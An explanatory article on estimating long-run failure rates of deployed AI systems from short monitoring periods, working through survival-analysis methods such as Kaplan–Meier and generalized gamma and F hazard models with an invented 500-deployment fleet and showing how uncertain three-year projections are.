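# Estimating long-run failure rates of deployed AI systems from short monitoring periods with flexible hazard models

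## What does it mean to project a failure rate beyond the period observed?

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that studies the time until an event, such as a death or a machine breakdown. Engineers call much the same methods reliability analysis. According to *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook from the US standards agency NIST, the methods began with nineteenth-century maritime and life insurers, who needed to calculate profitable rates. *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2021) applies the engineers' definition of reliability to AI, under which a reliable system performs its designed function for the intended period.

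The period a failure rate is meant to cover is usually much longer than the period observed. A company that installs an AI agent at several hundred customers may log its failures for 90 days and then have to make a decision that covers three years, such as the terms of a service contract, an insurance premium, or the size of the on-call team. A projection estimates the failure rate for the remaining 1,005 days by fitting a curve to the logged failures and extending it to the end of the three years.

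The example from here on is an invented fleet of 500 deployments of the same AI system. The operator watches each deployment for 90 days from the day it goes live. In that time, 40 have a first incident and 460 have none.

### What the record contains

A deployment is one unit under observation, which here is a customer installation but elsewhere may be a vehicle or a single agent run. An incident is a failure event, under a definition the operator fixes before looking at the data. Statistical methods don't supply that definition, and NIST leaves it to the reliability engineer and the customer. For AI systems, the choice can change the count considerably. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) would count an unauthorized action as a failure even if the task ends with the right answer, and would count it as a success when a system notices that its reasoning lacks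 support and passes the case to a person. An operator who logs only wrong answers will get a different count.

The monitoring window is the period during which the operator would have recorded any incident that occurred. Exposure is the amount of use inside that window. It can be measured in days, and Pan and colleagues also list miles, task-hours and tool calls. They reanalyze 479 disengagements (exits from autonomous mode) that four self-driving developers reported in California between December 2017 and November 2019, and the developers rank differently by raw count than by count per mile. Measuring the example fleet's exposure in calendar days has a similar weakness, because it counts a customer who sends ten tasks a day the same as one who sends ten thousand.

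The 460 deployments without an incident are right-censored, meaning the operator knows only that their first incident, if they ever have one, comes after day 90. Each still contributes 90 incident-free days to the estimate. *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013–2026* (Amer and Long, 2026), a study of 504,624 hard drives at a storage company, points out that leaving out the drives still running when last observed, or leaving out their running time, makes drives look less reliable than they are.

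Censoring is harmless only if deployments leave observation for reasons unrelated to their risk. *NICE DSU Technical Support Document 14* (Latimer, 2011), a guide for British drug appraisals, restricts the standard methods to that case. In the example, observation ends on day 90 for every deployment, so the condition holds. It would fail if customers switched the agent off after a run of near misses. The deployments most at risk would then drop out before having an incident, and the estimated failure rate would be too low.

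Estimates can also go wrong when a deployment was already in use before monitoring began. Such a deployment is left-truncated. It is in the data only because it lasted that long, and others of the same age that failed earlier were never logged. In *Prediction of remaining life of power transformers*, Hong, Meeker and McCalley (2009) studied 710 transformers, 62 of which had failed, from an energy company whose records began in 1980 and omitted units that were installed and failed before then. For one manufacturer, 27 of whose 28 units were truncated, the fitted hazard fell steeply with age. This contradicts what engineers know about aging insulation, and Hong and colleagues left the group out of the estimation. The remedy for truncation is to condition each truncated record on survival up to the age at which observation began. Measuring age from the first observation instead does not solve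 the problem, because it mixes old units with new ones.

### From the record to a curve

Three functions describe the timing of first incidents. The survival function S(t) is the probability that a deployment has had no incident by time t. The hazard h(t) is the rate of first incidents at time t among deployments that have had none. NIST compares it to a speedometer reading, which applies only at that instant. The cumulative hazard H(t) is the hazard added up from 0 to t. It is related to survival by S(t) = exp(−H(t)), or equivalently H(t) = −log S(t). H(t) can exceed 1, so it is not a probability.

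The usual way to estimate S(t) without assuming its shape is the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958. It starts at 1, and each incident multiplies it by (n − 1)/n, where n is the number of deployments that were incident-free and under observation just before that incident. In the example fleet, the first incident lowers the estimate to 499/500, the second to 498/500, and the fortieth to 460/500, or 0.92.

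If every deployment is observed to day 90, the estimate is the fraction that remain incident-free. The method becomes useful when some leave early. Suppose 20 of 500 deployments have an incident by day 45, then 100 incident-free customers cancel, and then 20 of the remaining 380 deployments have an incident. The estimate is 480/500 × 360/380 = 0.909, so about 9.1% have an incident by day 90. Dividing 40 by 500 gives 8%, but this assumes that the customers who left would have had no incidents in the remaining 45 days. Excluding those customers gives 40 out of 400, or 10%, but this ignores the 45 days in which they were observed without an incident.

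The Kaplan–Meier estimate ends at day 90 because no deployment is observed after that. Extending the curve as a flat line would assume that incidents stop. Latimer illustrates this with a trial whose follow-up ends after about 40 weeks, when roughly 45% of the treated patients are still event-free. The data directly give the average event-free time up to week 40 (the restricted mean survival time), but not the average without that limit. In the example fleet, the restricted mean over 90 days is 86.4 days if the 40 incidents are spread evenly across the window. Because S(t) can never rise, the data alone show only that the chance of an incident by day 1,095 is between 8% and 100%, ignoring sampling error.

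A parametric model replaces the Kaplan–Meier steps with a formula that has a few adjustable numbers, its parameters. To set them, one maximizes the likelihood, which measures how probable the observed record is under given parameter values. Jackson, in *flexsurv*, the guide to a software package for such models, writes it out:

- A deployment with an incident at time t contributes the density f(t) = h(t)S(t), which combines reaching t without an incident and having one then.
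- A censored deployment contributes S(t), the probability of getting that far.
- For a left-truncated deployment one divides its contribution by S(s), where s is its age when observation began.

The likelihood is the product of these contributions, which presumes that deployments fail independently of one another.

With d incidents over a total of T deployment-days at risk, the log-likelihood for a constant hazard h is d·log h − hT, which peaks at h = d/T. The 460 censored deployments contribute 90 days each. If the other 40 had their incidents evenly across the window, they contribute an average of 45 days each. T is then 43,200, and h is 40/43,200, or about 0.00093 per day. The Kaplan–Meier estimate gives H(90) = −log 0.92 = 0.0834, and dividing that by 90 days also gives about 0.00093.

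### The three-year projection

If that hazard stays constant for three years (1,095 days), the cumulative hazard reaches 1.01. S(1,095) is then 0.36, so the chance that a deployment has a first incident within that time is 64%.

The 64% figure assumes that the hazard stays constant. The monitoring window accounts for 8% of the cumulative hazard in that calculation, and the other 92% comes from the assumption. If the hazard permanently halves after day 90, the three-year figure is 42%. If it doubles, the figure is 86%, and if incidents stop altogether, it is 8%. All four scenarios assign the same probability to the 90-day record, so no test on that record can distinguish them.

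### First incidents, repeated incidents and fleet totals

The 64% is the chance that a given deployment has at least one incident. People often use it when they want a different number.

Operators restart or patch many AI systems after an incident, and those systems may fail again. NIST reserves the word "hazard" for first failures. For systems that return to service, it uses the rate of occurrence of failures, which is the slope over time of the expected cumulative number of failures per system. If incidents occur in every deployment at a constant rate of 0.00093 a day, regardless of earlier ones, the expected number per deployment over three years is 1.01. About 36% of deployments would have no incident in that time, while some would have two or three. If one incident makes the next more or less likely, first-incident data are not enough to estimate the repeat rate, and the analysis needs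 a model for repeated events.

The total number of incidents across a fleet depends on how many deployments there are and how old each one is. At a steady rate of 0.00093 incidents per deployment per day, an operator that grows from 500 deployments to 5,000 will go from about 42 incidents every 90 days to about 417, even though the failure rate of each deployment hasn't changed.

Hong and colleagues forecast the total number of failures in a fleet of transformers of different ages. For each of the 648 transformers in service, they computed the probability that it would fail by a future date, given that it had survived to its present age. This probability is 1 − S(w)/S(t), where S is the survival function, t is the present age and w is the age at the future date. They added these probabilities to get the expected number of failures by the end of each month over ten years. Under a constant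 hazard, each of the example fleet's 460 incident-free deployments has a 61% chance of a first incident between day 90 and day 1,095, so the operator should expect about 279 first incidents among them in that period.

### Why anyone fits a curve at all

Health economists can seldom decline to project survival beyond the observed period, even though the data settle little about it. Agencies that decide whether a health service should pay for a drug weigh its benefits over patients' lifetimes, and most trials end while many of the patients are still alive. Latimer and Adler (2022) explain in *Extrapolation beyond the end of trials to estimate long term survival* that the agencies need mean survival, which is the area under the whole survival curve, so they have to use a model to estimate survival in the years after the trial. Such projections are routine, and *Prevalence of Immature Survival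 Data for Anti-Cancer Drugs* (Gibbons and Latimer, 2024) reports that 41% of cancer appraisal decisions from 2015 to 2017 at NICE, the British appraisal body, relied on immature survival data. *NICE DSU Technical Support Document 26* (Oakley, Ren and colleagues, 2025) gives guidance on obtaining long-term survival estimates from experts for the period beyond the data.

The Cox model, the most familiar regression method in medical research, is of limited help for projection. It estimates how risk factors multiply the hazard but doesn't specify how the hazard itself changes over time, so there is no formula to extend past the observed period. Fu, Mt-Isa and colleagues (2021), in *Parmsurv*, prefer fully parametric models for extrapolation. Their software fits the generalized gamma and the generalized F, two families that include nearly all the standard curves.

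A formula can be extended past the data whether or not the extrapolation is justified. Latimer and Adler fitted six standard curves to one simulated trial. All six appeared to fit the trial data well, yet their estimates of mean survival on the new treatment ranged from 276 to 516 days, and of its advantage over the control from 61 to 182 days. Jackson (2023), in *survextrap*, calls short-term fit "a weak guide to long-term plausibility" and says that analysts generally choose the common curves because they are mathematically convenient and available in software.

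Engineers are sometimes better placed to extrapolate because they know why their units fail. The paper insulation in a transformer degrades over the years, and the unit fails when the voltage stress at any one of many spots first exceeds what the paper can withstand. This mechanism gives them reason to expect a rising hazard and to use the Weibull curve, which arises as a limit for the earliest of many failure times. Hong and colleagues trusted the mechanism over some of their data. Including seven transformers that had failed within five years of installation made the hazard look roughly constant, but they attributed those failures to defects and treated the seven units as censored.

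Anyone who projects an AI system's incidents from 90 days to three years needs either a reason to expect a particular shape for the failure-rate curve or longer records from a similar system. Those records don't have to match perfectly. *A simulation and case study to evaluate the extrapolation performance* (2025) found that adding moderately biased long-term data still gave better extrapolations than using the short trial alone. But even long records can have little data at the oldest ages. Amer and Long had 13 years of drive histories and 31,881 failures, but only 2% of the operating time came from drives more than eight years old. Models with similar three-year forecasts differed by up to 18 percentage points in their estimates of fifteen-year survival.

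## What failure patterns can the generalized gamma and generalized F describe?

A fitted curve can take only the shapes its formula allows. The constant-hazard projection for the example fleet has one parameter, while the generalized gamma (GG) has three and the generalized F (GF) has four. *How Uncertain is the Survival Extrapolation* compares seven models common in health economics and places six of them in the GF family. The exception is the Gompertz model, whose hazard grows or shrinks exponentially with time.

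With a large family, the analyst doesn't have to choose between a rising and a falling hazard before looking at the data. But each family still limits how the hazard can behave after the monitoring window ends. A GG hazard can rise forever, whereas a GF hazard must eventually fall unless the GF reduces to a GG.

### How the generalized gamma is built

E. W. Stacy published the GG in 1962, and R. L. Prentice rewrote it in 1974 in the form that most software now uses. It starts from the gamma distribution. Suppose a machine fails at its k-th shock, and shocks arrive at random at a constant rate. Its lifetime then follows a gamma distribution with shape k, and the formula also works when k is not a whole number. Let G be a gamma quantity with shape 1/Q² and scale 1. The time to the first incident is then

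T = e^μ × (Q²G)^(σ/Q).

G has mean 1/Q², so the bracket has mean 1. The location μ sets the time scale. Adding log 2 to μ doubles every failure time without changing the shape of the hazard. The scale σ, which must be positive, controls the spread of log T, and the shape Q controls its skew. The distribution of log T has a longer tail toward early failures when Q is positive and toward late failures when Q is negative. In the limit as Q approaches 0, log T is normally distributed.

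To write down the survival function, let z = (log t − μ)/σ and u = exp(Qz)/Q². Let I(k, u) be the probability that a gamma quantity with shape k and scale 1 is at most u, and let Φ be the same kind of probability for the standard normal distribution. Then, as Jackson sets out in slightly different symbols:

- For Q above 0, S(t) = 1 − I(1/Q², u).
- For Q equal to 0, S(t) = 1 − Φ(z).
- For Q below 0, S(t) = I(1/Q², u).

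The expression flips for negative Q because u then shrinks as t grows. In all three cases, S(t) starts at 1 and falls toward 0.

Fixing one or two of the parameters gives familiar distributions. For example, when Q = 1, the gamma shape is 1, so I(1, u) = 1 − exp(−u) and S(t) = exp(−(t/e^μ)^(1/σ)), which is the Weibull survival curve with shape 1/σ. If σ = 1 as well, S(t) = exp(−t/e^μ) and the hazard is constant at e^−μ. The example fleet's constant-hazard projection is therefore a GG with Q = σ = 1 and μ = 6.98, the logarithm of 1,080 days.

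| Distribution | Parameter values | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | Q = 1, σ = 1 | Constant |
| Weibull | Q = 1 | Rises if σ < 1, falls if σ > 1 |
| Gamma | Q = σ | Rises if σ < 1, falls if σ > 1, and levels off either way |
| Log-normal | Q = 0 | Rises, then falls |
| Inverse Weibull | Q = −1 | Rises, then falls |
| Inverse gamma | Q = −σ | Rises, then falls |

Sources use different symbols for these parameters. *Parametric survival analysis and taxonomy of hazard functions* (Cox, Chu and colleagues, 2007) uses β for μ and λ for Q, as does the Parmsurv software by Fu and colleagues. *Statistical Considerations for Evaluating Treatment Effect under Various Non-proportional Hazard Scenarios* (2024) uses τ for Q. Elsewhere λ is often a failure rate, so a reader who sees "λ = 1.1" in a GG report should check which is meant.

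Some versions of the formula also leave out part of the family. Stacy's original has a shape b, a scale and a second shape k, where b = Q/σ and k = 1/Q². Since k is positive and finite, Q can approach 0 but cannot reach it or go below it. The help page *Generalized gamma distribution* for the R package flexsurv recommends Prentice's version for this reason and because it is more numerically stable near the log-normal. *Multilevel network meta-regression for general likelihoods* (2024) uses a third version, due to Lawless, and notes that it excludes the inverse gamma and the inverse Weibull. The excluded members behave differently from the rest in the long run, so an analyst who uses Stacy's or Lawless's version rules out that behavior before fitting the model.

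### Four hazard shapes

When Q is positive, the hazard's behavior at small and large t determines its shape. The density of T is proportional to t^(a−1) × exp(−(t/θ)^b), where a = 1/(Qσ), b = Q/σ, and θ is a time scale that depends on all three parameters of the distribution.

Near time zero, the exponential factor and S(t) are both close to 1. The hazard is the density divided by S(t), so it behaves like t^(a−1). It starts at infinity if a is below 1 and at zero if a is above 1. At large t, the exponential factor dominates, and the cumulative hazard grows like t^b. The hazard is the slope of the cumulative hazard, so it behaves like t^(b−1). It falls toward zero if b is below 1 and grows without limit if b is above 1.

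This leaves open whether the hazard changes direction in between. Glaser (1978), in *Bathtub and Related Failure Rate Characterizations*, gave a test that determines this without the incomplete gamma function. The test uses η(t) = −f′(t)/f(t), where f is the density. If η only rises or only falls, the hazard does the same. If η falls and then rises, the hazard is either bathtub-shaped or increasing, depending on its behavior near zero. If η rises and then falls, the hazard is either an upside-down bathtub or decreasing, again depending on its behavior near zero.

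For the GG with positive Q, differentiating gives

t² × η′(t) = (a − 1) + b(b − 1)(t/θ)^b.

The first term is fixed, and the second moves steadily away from zero as t grows. Their sum can therefore change sign at most once, so the hazard can switch between rising and falling at most once. A hazard that falls at first and rises at the end must be bathtub-shaped, and one that rises at first and falls at the end must be arc-shaped. Jones and Noufaily reach the same classification by a different proof in *Log-Location-Scale-Log-Concave Distributions for Survival and Reliability Analysis*.

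The table gives the conditions on Q and σ for each shape, with an example. Every example sets μ so that 8% of deployments have a first incident by day 90, as in the example fleet. The fourth column shows how many of the 40 incidents the model predicts for the first 45 days.

| Hazard shape (Q > 0) | Condition | Example | Incidents by day 45 | First incident by day 1,095 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing | σ below both Q and 1/Q | Q = 1, σ = 0.5, μ = 5.74 | 10 | over 99.9% |
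| Decreasing | σ above both Q and 1/Q | Q = 1, σ = 2, μ = 9.47 | 29 | 25% |
| Bathtub | σ between 1/Q and Q, so Q > 1 | Q = 2, σ = 1, μ = 9.05 | 28 | 28% |
| Arc | σ between Q and 1/Q, so Q < 1 | Q = 0.5, σ = 1, μ = 6.32 | 14 | 81% |

On the boundaries, where a or b equals 1, the hazard is monotone. It is constant only when both equal 1, which gives the exponential distribution.

Knowing the shape of a hazard is of little use to an operator without a time scale. The bathtub example reaches its lowest point at about day 5,100, some 14 years after launch. Its hazard falls throughout a three-year contract, and it differs from the decreasing example by one expected incident in the first 45 days. The arc example peaks at about day 340, so its hazard rises throughout the monitoring window. For given values of Q and σ, the hazard always turns when the same fraction of deployments have had an incident,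 whatever the value of μ. This fraction is 38% in the arc example and 59% in the bathtub example. A record that ends when 8% of deployments have had an incident doesn't reach either turn.

When Q is zero or negative, the hazard is always an arc, meaning it rises and then falls. Glaser's test shows this quickly for the log-normal (Q = 0). For negative Q, if T is a GG time with shape Q, then 1/T is a GG quantity with shape −Q, and Jones and Noufaily point out that taking reciprocals in this way always produces an arc.

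Engineers traditionally explain a bathtub-shaped hazard as three phases with different causes. For human lifetimes, Glaser describes early deaths from hereditary defects, then deaths from accidents, and finally deaths from wear. The generalized gamma's bathtub needn't have a flat middle, and Burke, Jones and Noufaily (2019), in *A Flexible Parametric Modelling Framework for Survival Analysis*, prefer to call such hazards "down-then-up". A fitted bathtub is therefore not evidence that a system has gone through three phases with different causes.

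The extra flexibility matters in real data. Jackson fitted both a Weibull and a GG to the records of 686 breast cancer patients, 299 of whom died or had a recurrence. The observed hazard rose and then declined. A Weibull hazard cannot change direction, so it missed the decline, while the GG captured both phases. Cox and colleagues used the GG family to model survival after an AIDS diagnosis in four eras of HIV treatment, and the shape of the hazard differed greatly between eras. One of the programs that Johns Hopkins published with that study fits the best two-parameter model in each era, so the GG family was also useful for choosing simpler models.

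Another three-parameter family would add little. Burke and colleagues compared the GG with the exponentiated Weibull and the power generalized Weibull, which can produce the same four hazard shapes. When all three had the same median and the same powers of t at both ends, their hazards were very similar. Jones and Noufaily found, however, that the power generalized Weibull has a sharper peak in its arc-shaped hazards and a shallower valley in its bathtub-shaped ones.

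### The generalized F

The GF replaces the single gamma quantity with a ratio of two. Let G₁ and G₂ be independent gamma quantities with shapes s1 and s2, and divide each by its own mean. The ratio Y = (G₁/s1)/(G₂/s2) follows the F distribution, well known from the analysis of variance, with 2·s1 and 2·s2 degrees of freedom. The time to the first incident is then

T = e^μ × Y^(σ/δ).

Here s1 and s2 are awkward to estimate directly, because one of them goes to infinity as the GF approaches a GG. Prentice therefore replaced them in 1975 with Q, which can take any value, and P, which is positive. flexsurv's *Generalized F distribution* gives the conversion:

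- δ = √(Q² + 2P)
- s1 = 2/(Q² + 2P + Qδ)
- s2 = 2/(Q² + 2P − Qδ)

When Q is positive and P shrinks to zero, s1 tends to 1/Q², s2 tends to infinity and δ tends to Q. A gamma quantity with a very large shape hardly varies around its mean, so the denominator of Y tends to 1. This leaves one gamma quantity raised to the power σ/Q, which is the GG. For negative Q, the numerator tends to 1 instead, and the result is a GG with negative Q.

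The survival function uses the beta distribution. With w = δ(log t − μ)/σ, S(t) is the probability that a beta quantity with parameters s2 and s1 is at most s2/(s2 + s1·e^w). Setting Q = 0 and P = 1 makes s1 = s2 = 1, and the expression reduces to

S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/e^μ)^(√2/σ)).

This is the log-logistic curve, which the generalized gamma doesn't contain. Keeping Q at 0 and letting P vary gives the generalized log-logistic, with s1 = s2 = 1/P.

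### What happens in the tail

The tail is the curve's behavior far beyond the monitoring window. In both families, it depends on how a very long incident-free time can arise.

In a GG with positive Q, T is large only when G is large. Large gamma values are exponentially rare, so S(t) eventually falls about as fast as exp(−(t/e^μ)^(Q/σ)/Q²), a Weibull-like tail with shape Q/σ. At large t, the hazard rises if Q > σ, falls if Q < σ, and levels off if Q = σ.

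With negative Q, T is large when the gamma quantity G is small. The probability that G, with shape k, falls below a small number ε is proportional to ε^k. S(t) therefore falls only as a power of t, t^(−1/(σ|Q|)), and the hazard falls as 1/(σ|Q|t). The log-normal, at Q = 0, lies between the negative-Q and positive-Q cases. Its hazard eventually falls roughly as (log t)/(σ²t), a little more slowly than 1/t.

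Every GF with P above 0 also has a gamma quantity in its denominator. By the same argument, S(t) eventually falls as t^(−c), where c = s2·δ/σ, and the hazard eventually falls as c/t. This holds for every Q, even when the corresponding GG would have a rising hazard.

Under a hazard of c/t, the chance of surviving from one age to another depends only on the ratio of the two ages. A deployment that has reached a late age t without an incident has a chance of about 2^(−c) of reaching 2t without one. With c = 1, that chance is one half, whether t is five years or fifty. The remaining incident-free time therefore grows in proportion to the time already survived.

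Such a slow decline can also leave the GF without a finite mean incident-free time, because the area under t^(−c) is infinite when c is 1 or less. Wang, Crawford and colleagues (2023), in *reslife*, derived the mean in closed form and found it undefined when s2 is below σ/δ, which is the same condition as c below 1. Their formula also diverges at c = 1. A GG with negative Q has no finite mean when σ|Q| is 1 or more. Only a GG with Q at or above 0 is certain to have a finite mean.

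The subfamily with s1 = 1 and σ = δ illustrates this in the example fleet. Its survival function is S(t) = (1 + t/(s2·e^μ))^(−s2), and its hazard is 1/(e^μ + t/s2), which always falls over time. As s2 goes to infinity, the hazard becomes constant. In each row below, μ is again set so that 8% of deployments have a first incident by day 90.

| s2 | P | Incidents by day 45 (of 40) | First incident by day 1,095 | Mean incident-free time |
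|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (exponential) | 0 | 20.4 | 64% | about 1,080 days |
| 10 | 0.18 | 20.5 | 62% | about 1,190 days |
| 1 (log-logistic) | 1 | 20.8 | 51% | infinite |
| 0.1 | 1.82 | 24.5 | 25% | infinite |

The exponential and the log-logistic differ by less than half an expected incident in the first 45 days, and by 13 percentage points at three years. At ten years, the exponential gives 97% and the log-logistic gives 78%. *A tractable Bayesian joint model for longitudinal and survival data* (2021) warns in general terms that short follow-up and heavy censoring make it harder to estimate parameters that control the tail.

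An infinite mean may not matter for a question with a deadline, because the infinity comes from deployments that run for centuries, which nobody is planning for. The average incident-free time within the first three years is 747 days under the log-logistic and 688 days under the exponential. An infinite mean is still useless as a summary, and even finite means can lie well beyond the data. Wang and colleagues used a GG to estimate the mean time to death or recurrence for a patient from Jackson's breast cancer data who had already gone one year without either. Their estimate was a further 7.19 years, although the patients had been under observation for only about three years on average. They also used Stacy's version of the formula, which rules out the slowest tails.

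### What the fourth parameter adds and takes away

The generalized F (GF) can approximate any generalized gamma (GG) arbitrarily closely, so its best fit to the monitoring window is at least as good. Its fourth parameter, P, also adds the log-logistic and a hazard shape that the GG lacks. But the hazard must eventually fall for any P above 0, so only the GG limit allows a long-run hazard that is constant or rising.

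Near that limit, the hazard can start falling very late. When Q is positive and P is small, c is roughly 2Q/(σP), which is large, and the hazard may track a rising GG hazard for years before it falls. A three-year projection can then look much the same under either family. The constraint matters more when the fitted P is well above zero. An operator may then take a falling hazard at three years as a finding from the data, when any GF with a substantial P would eventually have produced a fall.

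In a simulated example from Fu and colleagues, the GF's fourth parameter didn't improve the fit. They generated 100 lifetimes with random censoring and a hazard that was constant over time for any given age and sex. The best GG and the best GF had the same log-likelihood to three decimals, −55.998, so the GF was two points worse on the AIC, a measure of fit that adds a two-point penalty for each parameter. Fitting the GF can also fail: *How Uncertain is the Survival Extrapolation* originally included it as an eighth model, then left it out because the estimation didn't always converge under the default settings.

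Drawing on Cox's 2008 classification, Fu and colleagues say that the GF offers the GG's four hazard shapes as well as hazards that are "decreasing but not monotone". Their list includes the GG itself, the limit at P = 0. When P is above 0, the hazard eventually falls, which rules out the increasing and bathtub shapes. Of the GG's four shapes, that leaves decreasing and arc-shaped hazards, and Jones and Noufaily prove that these are the only possibilities when s1 is at least 1.

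When s1 is below 1, the hazard can also fall, rise to a hump and fall again. For example, suppose s1 = 0.1, s2 = 1 and δ/σ = 5 (equivalently, Q = 2.71, P = 1.82 and σ = 0.66), with e^μ equal to 631 days. The hazard falls from 0.0023 per day at day 100 to 0.0020 at day 250, climbs to 0.0035 at day 1,100 and drops to 0.0010 by day 5,000. An operator who saw only the first three years would mistake this for a bathtub-shaped hazard.

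For the GF, the sign of Glaser's η′ depends on a quadratic expression in a power of t, so it changes at most twice. This limits the hazard to three shapes: it can rise and then fall (an arc), fall throughout, or fall, rise to a single hump and fall again.

### Patterns outside both families

A new system's failure rate may well drop during the first months and then settle at a steady background level, but the GG can describe this pattern only in a special case. For positive Q, the hazard is eventually proportional to t^(Q/σ−1), so it levels off at a positive value only if Q equals σ exactly, which gives the gamma distribution. A fit that estimates Q and σ separately will almost never find them exactly equal, so the extrapolated hazard will drift toward zero or infinity. The drift may be slow. If Q/σ is 0.9, the late hazard falls by about 22% between day 90 and day 1,095, and if it is 1.1,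 the hazard rises by about 28%. An operator who has good reason to expect a steady background rate should include one explicitly in the model.

Neither family can follow a hazard with several humps, such as a failure rate that climbs after every monthly release, because the GG hazard changes direction at most once and the GF hazard at most twice. The best fit will smooth over the humps, and its final direction may depend on whether the monitoring window ended during a climb or a drop.

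Mixing different kinds of items in a fleet can also make the hazard change direction more often. Glaser considers a population that combines a group with a falling hazard and a group with a rising one. If both groups have gamma lifetimes with the same scale, the population's hazard is a bathtub. If both have Weibull lifetimes, it falls, rises and finally falls again, because in the end only the group with the falling hazard is left. Glaser corrects an earlier paper on electron tubes that had described the Weibull mixture's hazard as a bathtub. A GG can't reproduce the final fall after a rise. A GF hazard can fall, rise and fall again, but its final fall always follows c/t, regardless of how the hazards of the real groups behave.

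The GG and GF cannot describe sudden jumps because their hazards are smooth functions of time. If a change on day 60 doubles the hazard overnight, a fitted GG or GF will spread the increase over the weeks before and after. The fitted hazard may then keep rising past day 90, although the true hazard has been flat since the jump. The Gompertz curve, familiar from adult human mortality, is also smooth, but neither family includes it because its exponential rise is faster in the long run than any power of t.

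Finally, neither family allows for deployments that never fail, because S(t) goes to 0 in every GG and every GF. A deployment might never fail if, for example, the customer never uses the feature that triggers the fault. Medical statisticians have the same problem with cured patients, and they use survival curves that level off above zero. In the simplest version, S(t) = π + (1 − π)S₀(t), where π is the share that will never have the event and S₀ is an ordinary survival function for the rest. Burke and colleagues modify the power generalized Weibull so that some parameter values leave a permanent share of survivors. A Gompertz hazard that shrinks exponentially has the same effect, because its cumulative hazard approaches a finite limit.

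If only 10% of the example fleet's deployments can ever have an incident, the 8% that had one by day 90 are most of the vulnerable ones, and the share with an incident within three years can't exceed 10%. The GG with a decreasing hazard in the table above gives 25%.

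## How much can a few dozen incidents say about the long run?

The 40 incidents in the example fleet give a fairly good estimate of the early level of risk. A count of 40 has a standard error of about √40, or 6.3, so the cumulative hazard over the window, 0.083, is uncertain by about 16%. A three-year projection also depends on how the hazard changes over time, and 40 incidents contain much less information about that. Operators usually don't know which family of curves is right, and even if they did, they would be unsure of the curve's shape within that family.

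### Uncertainty within one family

Suppose first that the Weibull family is right. Its cumulative hazard is then H(t) = 0.0834 × (t/90)^k, where the shape k is 1/σ in the GG's notation. The hazard falls over time if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. The survival curve passes through S(90) = 0.92 for every k.

| Shape k | Incidents by day 45 (of 40) | First incident by day 1,095 |
|---|---|---|
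| 0.7 | 25.0 | 38% |
| 1.0 | 20.4 | 64% |
| 1.3 | 16.6 | 88% |

Only the timing of the 40 incidents can separate these curves. When incidents are rare, the chance of one by day t is close to H(t), which is proportional to t^k. So if an incident occurred within a window of τ days, the probability that it occurred by day t is about (t/τ)^k. For an incident on day t, let y = log(τ/t), which is large for early incidents and zero on the last day. Then y exceeds a value x when t is below τe^(−x), which has probability e^(−kx). The y values therefore follow an exponential distribution with rate k, and estimating the shape k is the same problem as estimating a constant hazard.

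For N incidents, the log-likelihood is N log k − kΣy. It peaks at k = N/Σy, and its curvature there is N/k². The standard error is one over the square root of the curvature:

SE(k) ≈ k/√N.

With 40 incidents and a shape near 1, the formula gives 0.16. The 460 incident-free deployments don't appear in it. They help estimate the level of the hazard, but they carry almost no information about its shape when every monitoring window has the same length.

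The lecture notes *TMA4275 LIFETIME ANALYSIS Slides 15* (Lindqvist, 2015) use the same estimate for machines that engineers repair after each failure. In the worked example, three machines fail six times in total. The estimated shape is 1.19, with a 95% interval from 0.50 to 2.25, so the failure rate could be falling steeply or rising steeply. The formula overestimates the shape by a factor of N/(N − 1) on average, and NIST's *Power law (Duane) model* corrects for this by using N − 1 in place of N. The correction lowers the estimate from 0.54 to 0.48 for a 1,500-hour test with ten failures, but would lower it by only 2.5% for 40 incidents.

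If the example fleet's incidents give a shape estimate of exactly 1.0, then 0.7 and 1.3 are each 1.9 standard errors away, about the limit of what the record can exclude. An exact calculation gives a 95% interval of 0.71 to 1.33. Across that interval, with the 90-day failure probability held at 8%, the three-year probability ranges from 39% to 90%. Estimating the shape to within 0.1 would take about 384 incidents, or some 4,800 deployments, and the three-year probability would still range from 55% to 73%.

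Engineers have faced this problem with far fewer failures. Gotwalt, Xu and colleagues (2018), in *Applications of the Fractional-Random-Weight Bootstrap*, fitted a Weibull curve to the service records of 1,703 aircraft engines, including six whose bearing cages had failed. Their curve implies that 36% of the cages will fail by 8,000 hours, while the design allowed for 10%. Tian, Lewis-Beck and colleagues (2022), in *Specifying Prior Distributions in Reliability Applications*, computed a confidence interval of 2.6% to 99.99% for that 36% and called it "not useful". The interval includes 10%, so it doesn't settle whether the cages need a redesign.

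### Uncertainty between families

The Weibull calculation assumes that the hazard follows a power of time. An operator could equally well fit a log-logistic curve with shape 1 and a scale of 1,035 days, which has a hazard of 1/(1,035 + t). This curve matches the constant hazard's 8% at day 90 but gives 51% instead of 64% at three years. During the window, its hazard falls from 0.00097 to 0.00089 per day, staying within about 4% of the constant hazard.

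By three years the two hazards are a factor of two apart, and at ten years a factor of 4.3.

The operator would need roughly 7,000 incidents for the difference between the two curves to reach two standard errors, which would require watching about 87,000 deployments for 90 days. Watching the original 500 deployments for a full year would bring the difference to only about one standard error.

Kearns and colleagues give a similar example with more families of curves in *How Uncertain is the Survival Extrapolation*. They simulated 400 patients with a constant hazard, cut off the follow-up at one year and fitted seven standard curves, all of which appeared to fit well. When extrapolated to four years, the exponential curve gave a hazard of 1.16 per year, the generalized gamma 0.57 and the log-logistic 0.28.

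### What a third and fourth parameter do to the fit

The GG contains both the Weibull and the log-normal, but an operator can't choose between them by fitting the GG to a short record. In practice, 40 incidents determine the level of the hazard during the window and, roughly, its slope. The GG has three parameters, so a line of parameter combinations matches any given level and slope. Here are three points on such a line for the example fleet.

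| Q | σ | μ | Incidents by day 45 (of 40) | First incident by day 1,095 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 6.78 | 20.0 | 87% |
| 1 (exponential) | 1 | 6.98 | 20.4 | 64% |
| 0 (log-normal) | 2.06 | 7.39 | 20.4 | 42% |

If the 40 incidents fall evenly across the window, the log-likelihoods of these three fits lie within about half a unit of each other. That gap is well below the 1.92-unit drop from the maximum needed to exclude a parameter value from the usual 95% interval. Yet by day 1,095, the hazards in the top and bottom rows differ by a factor of nearly 13.

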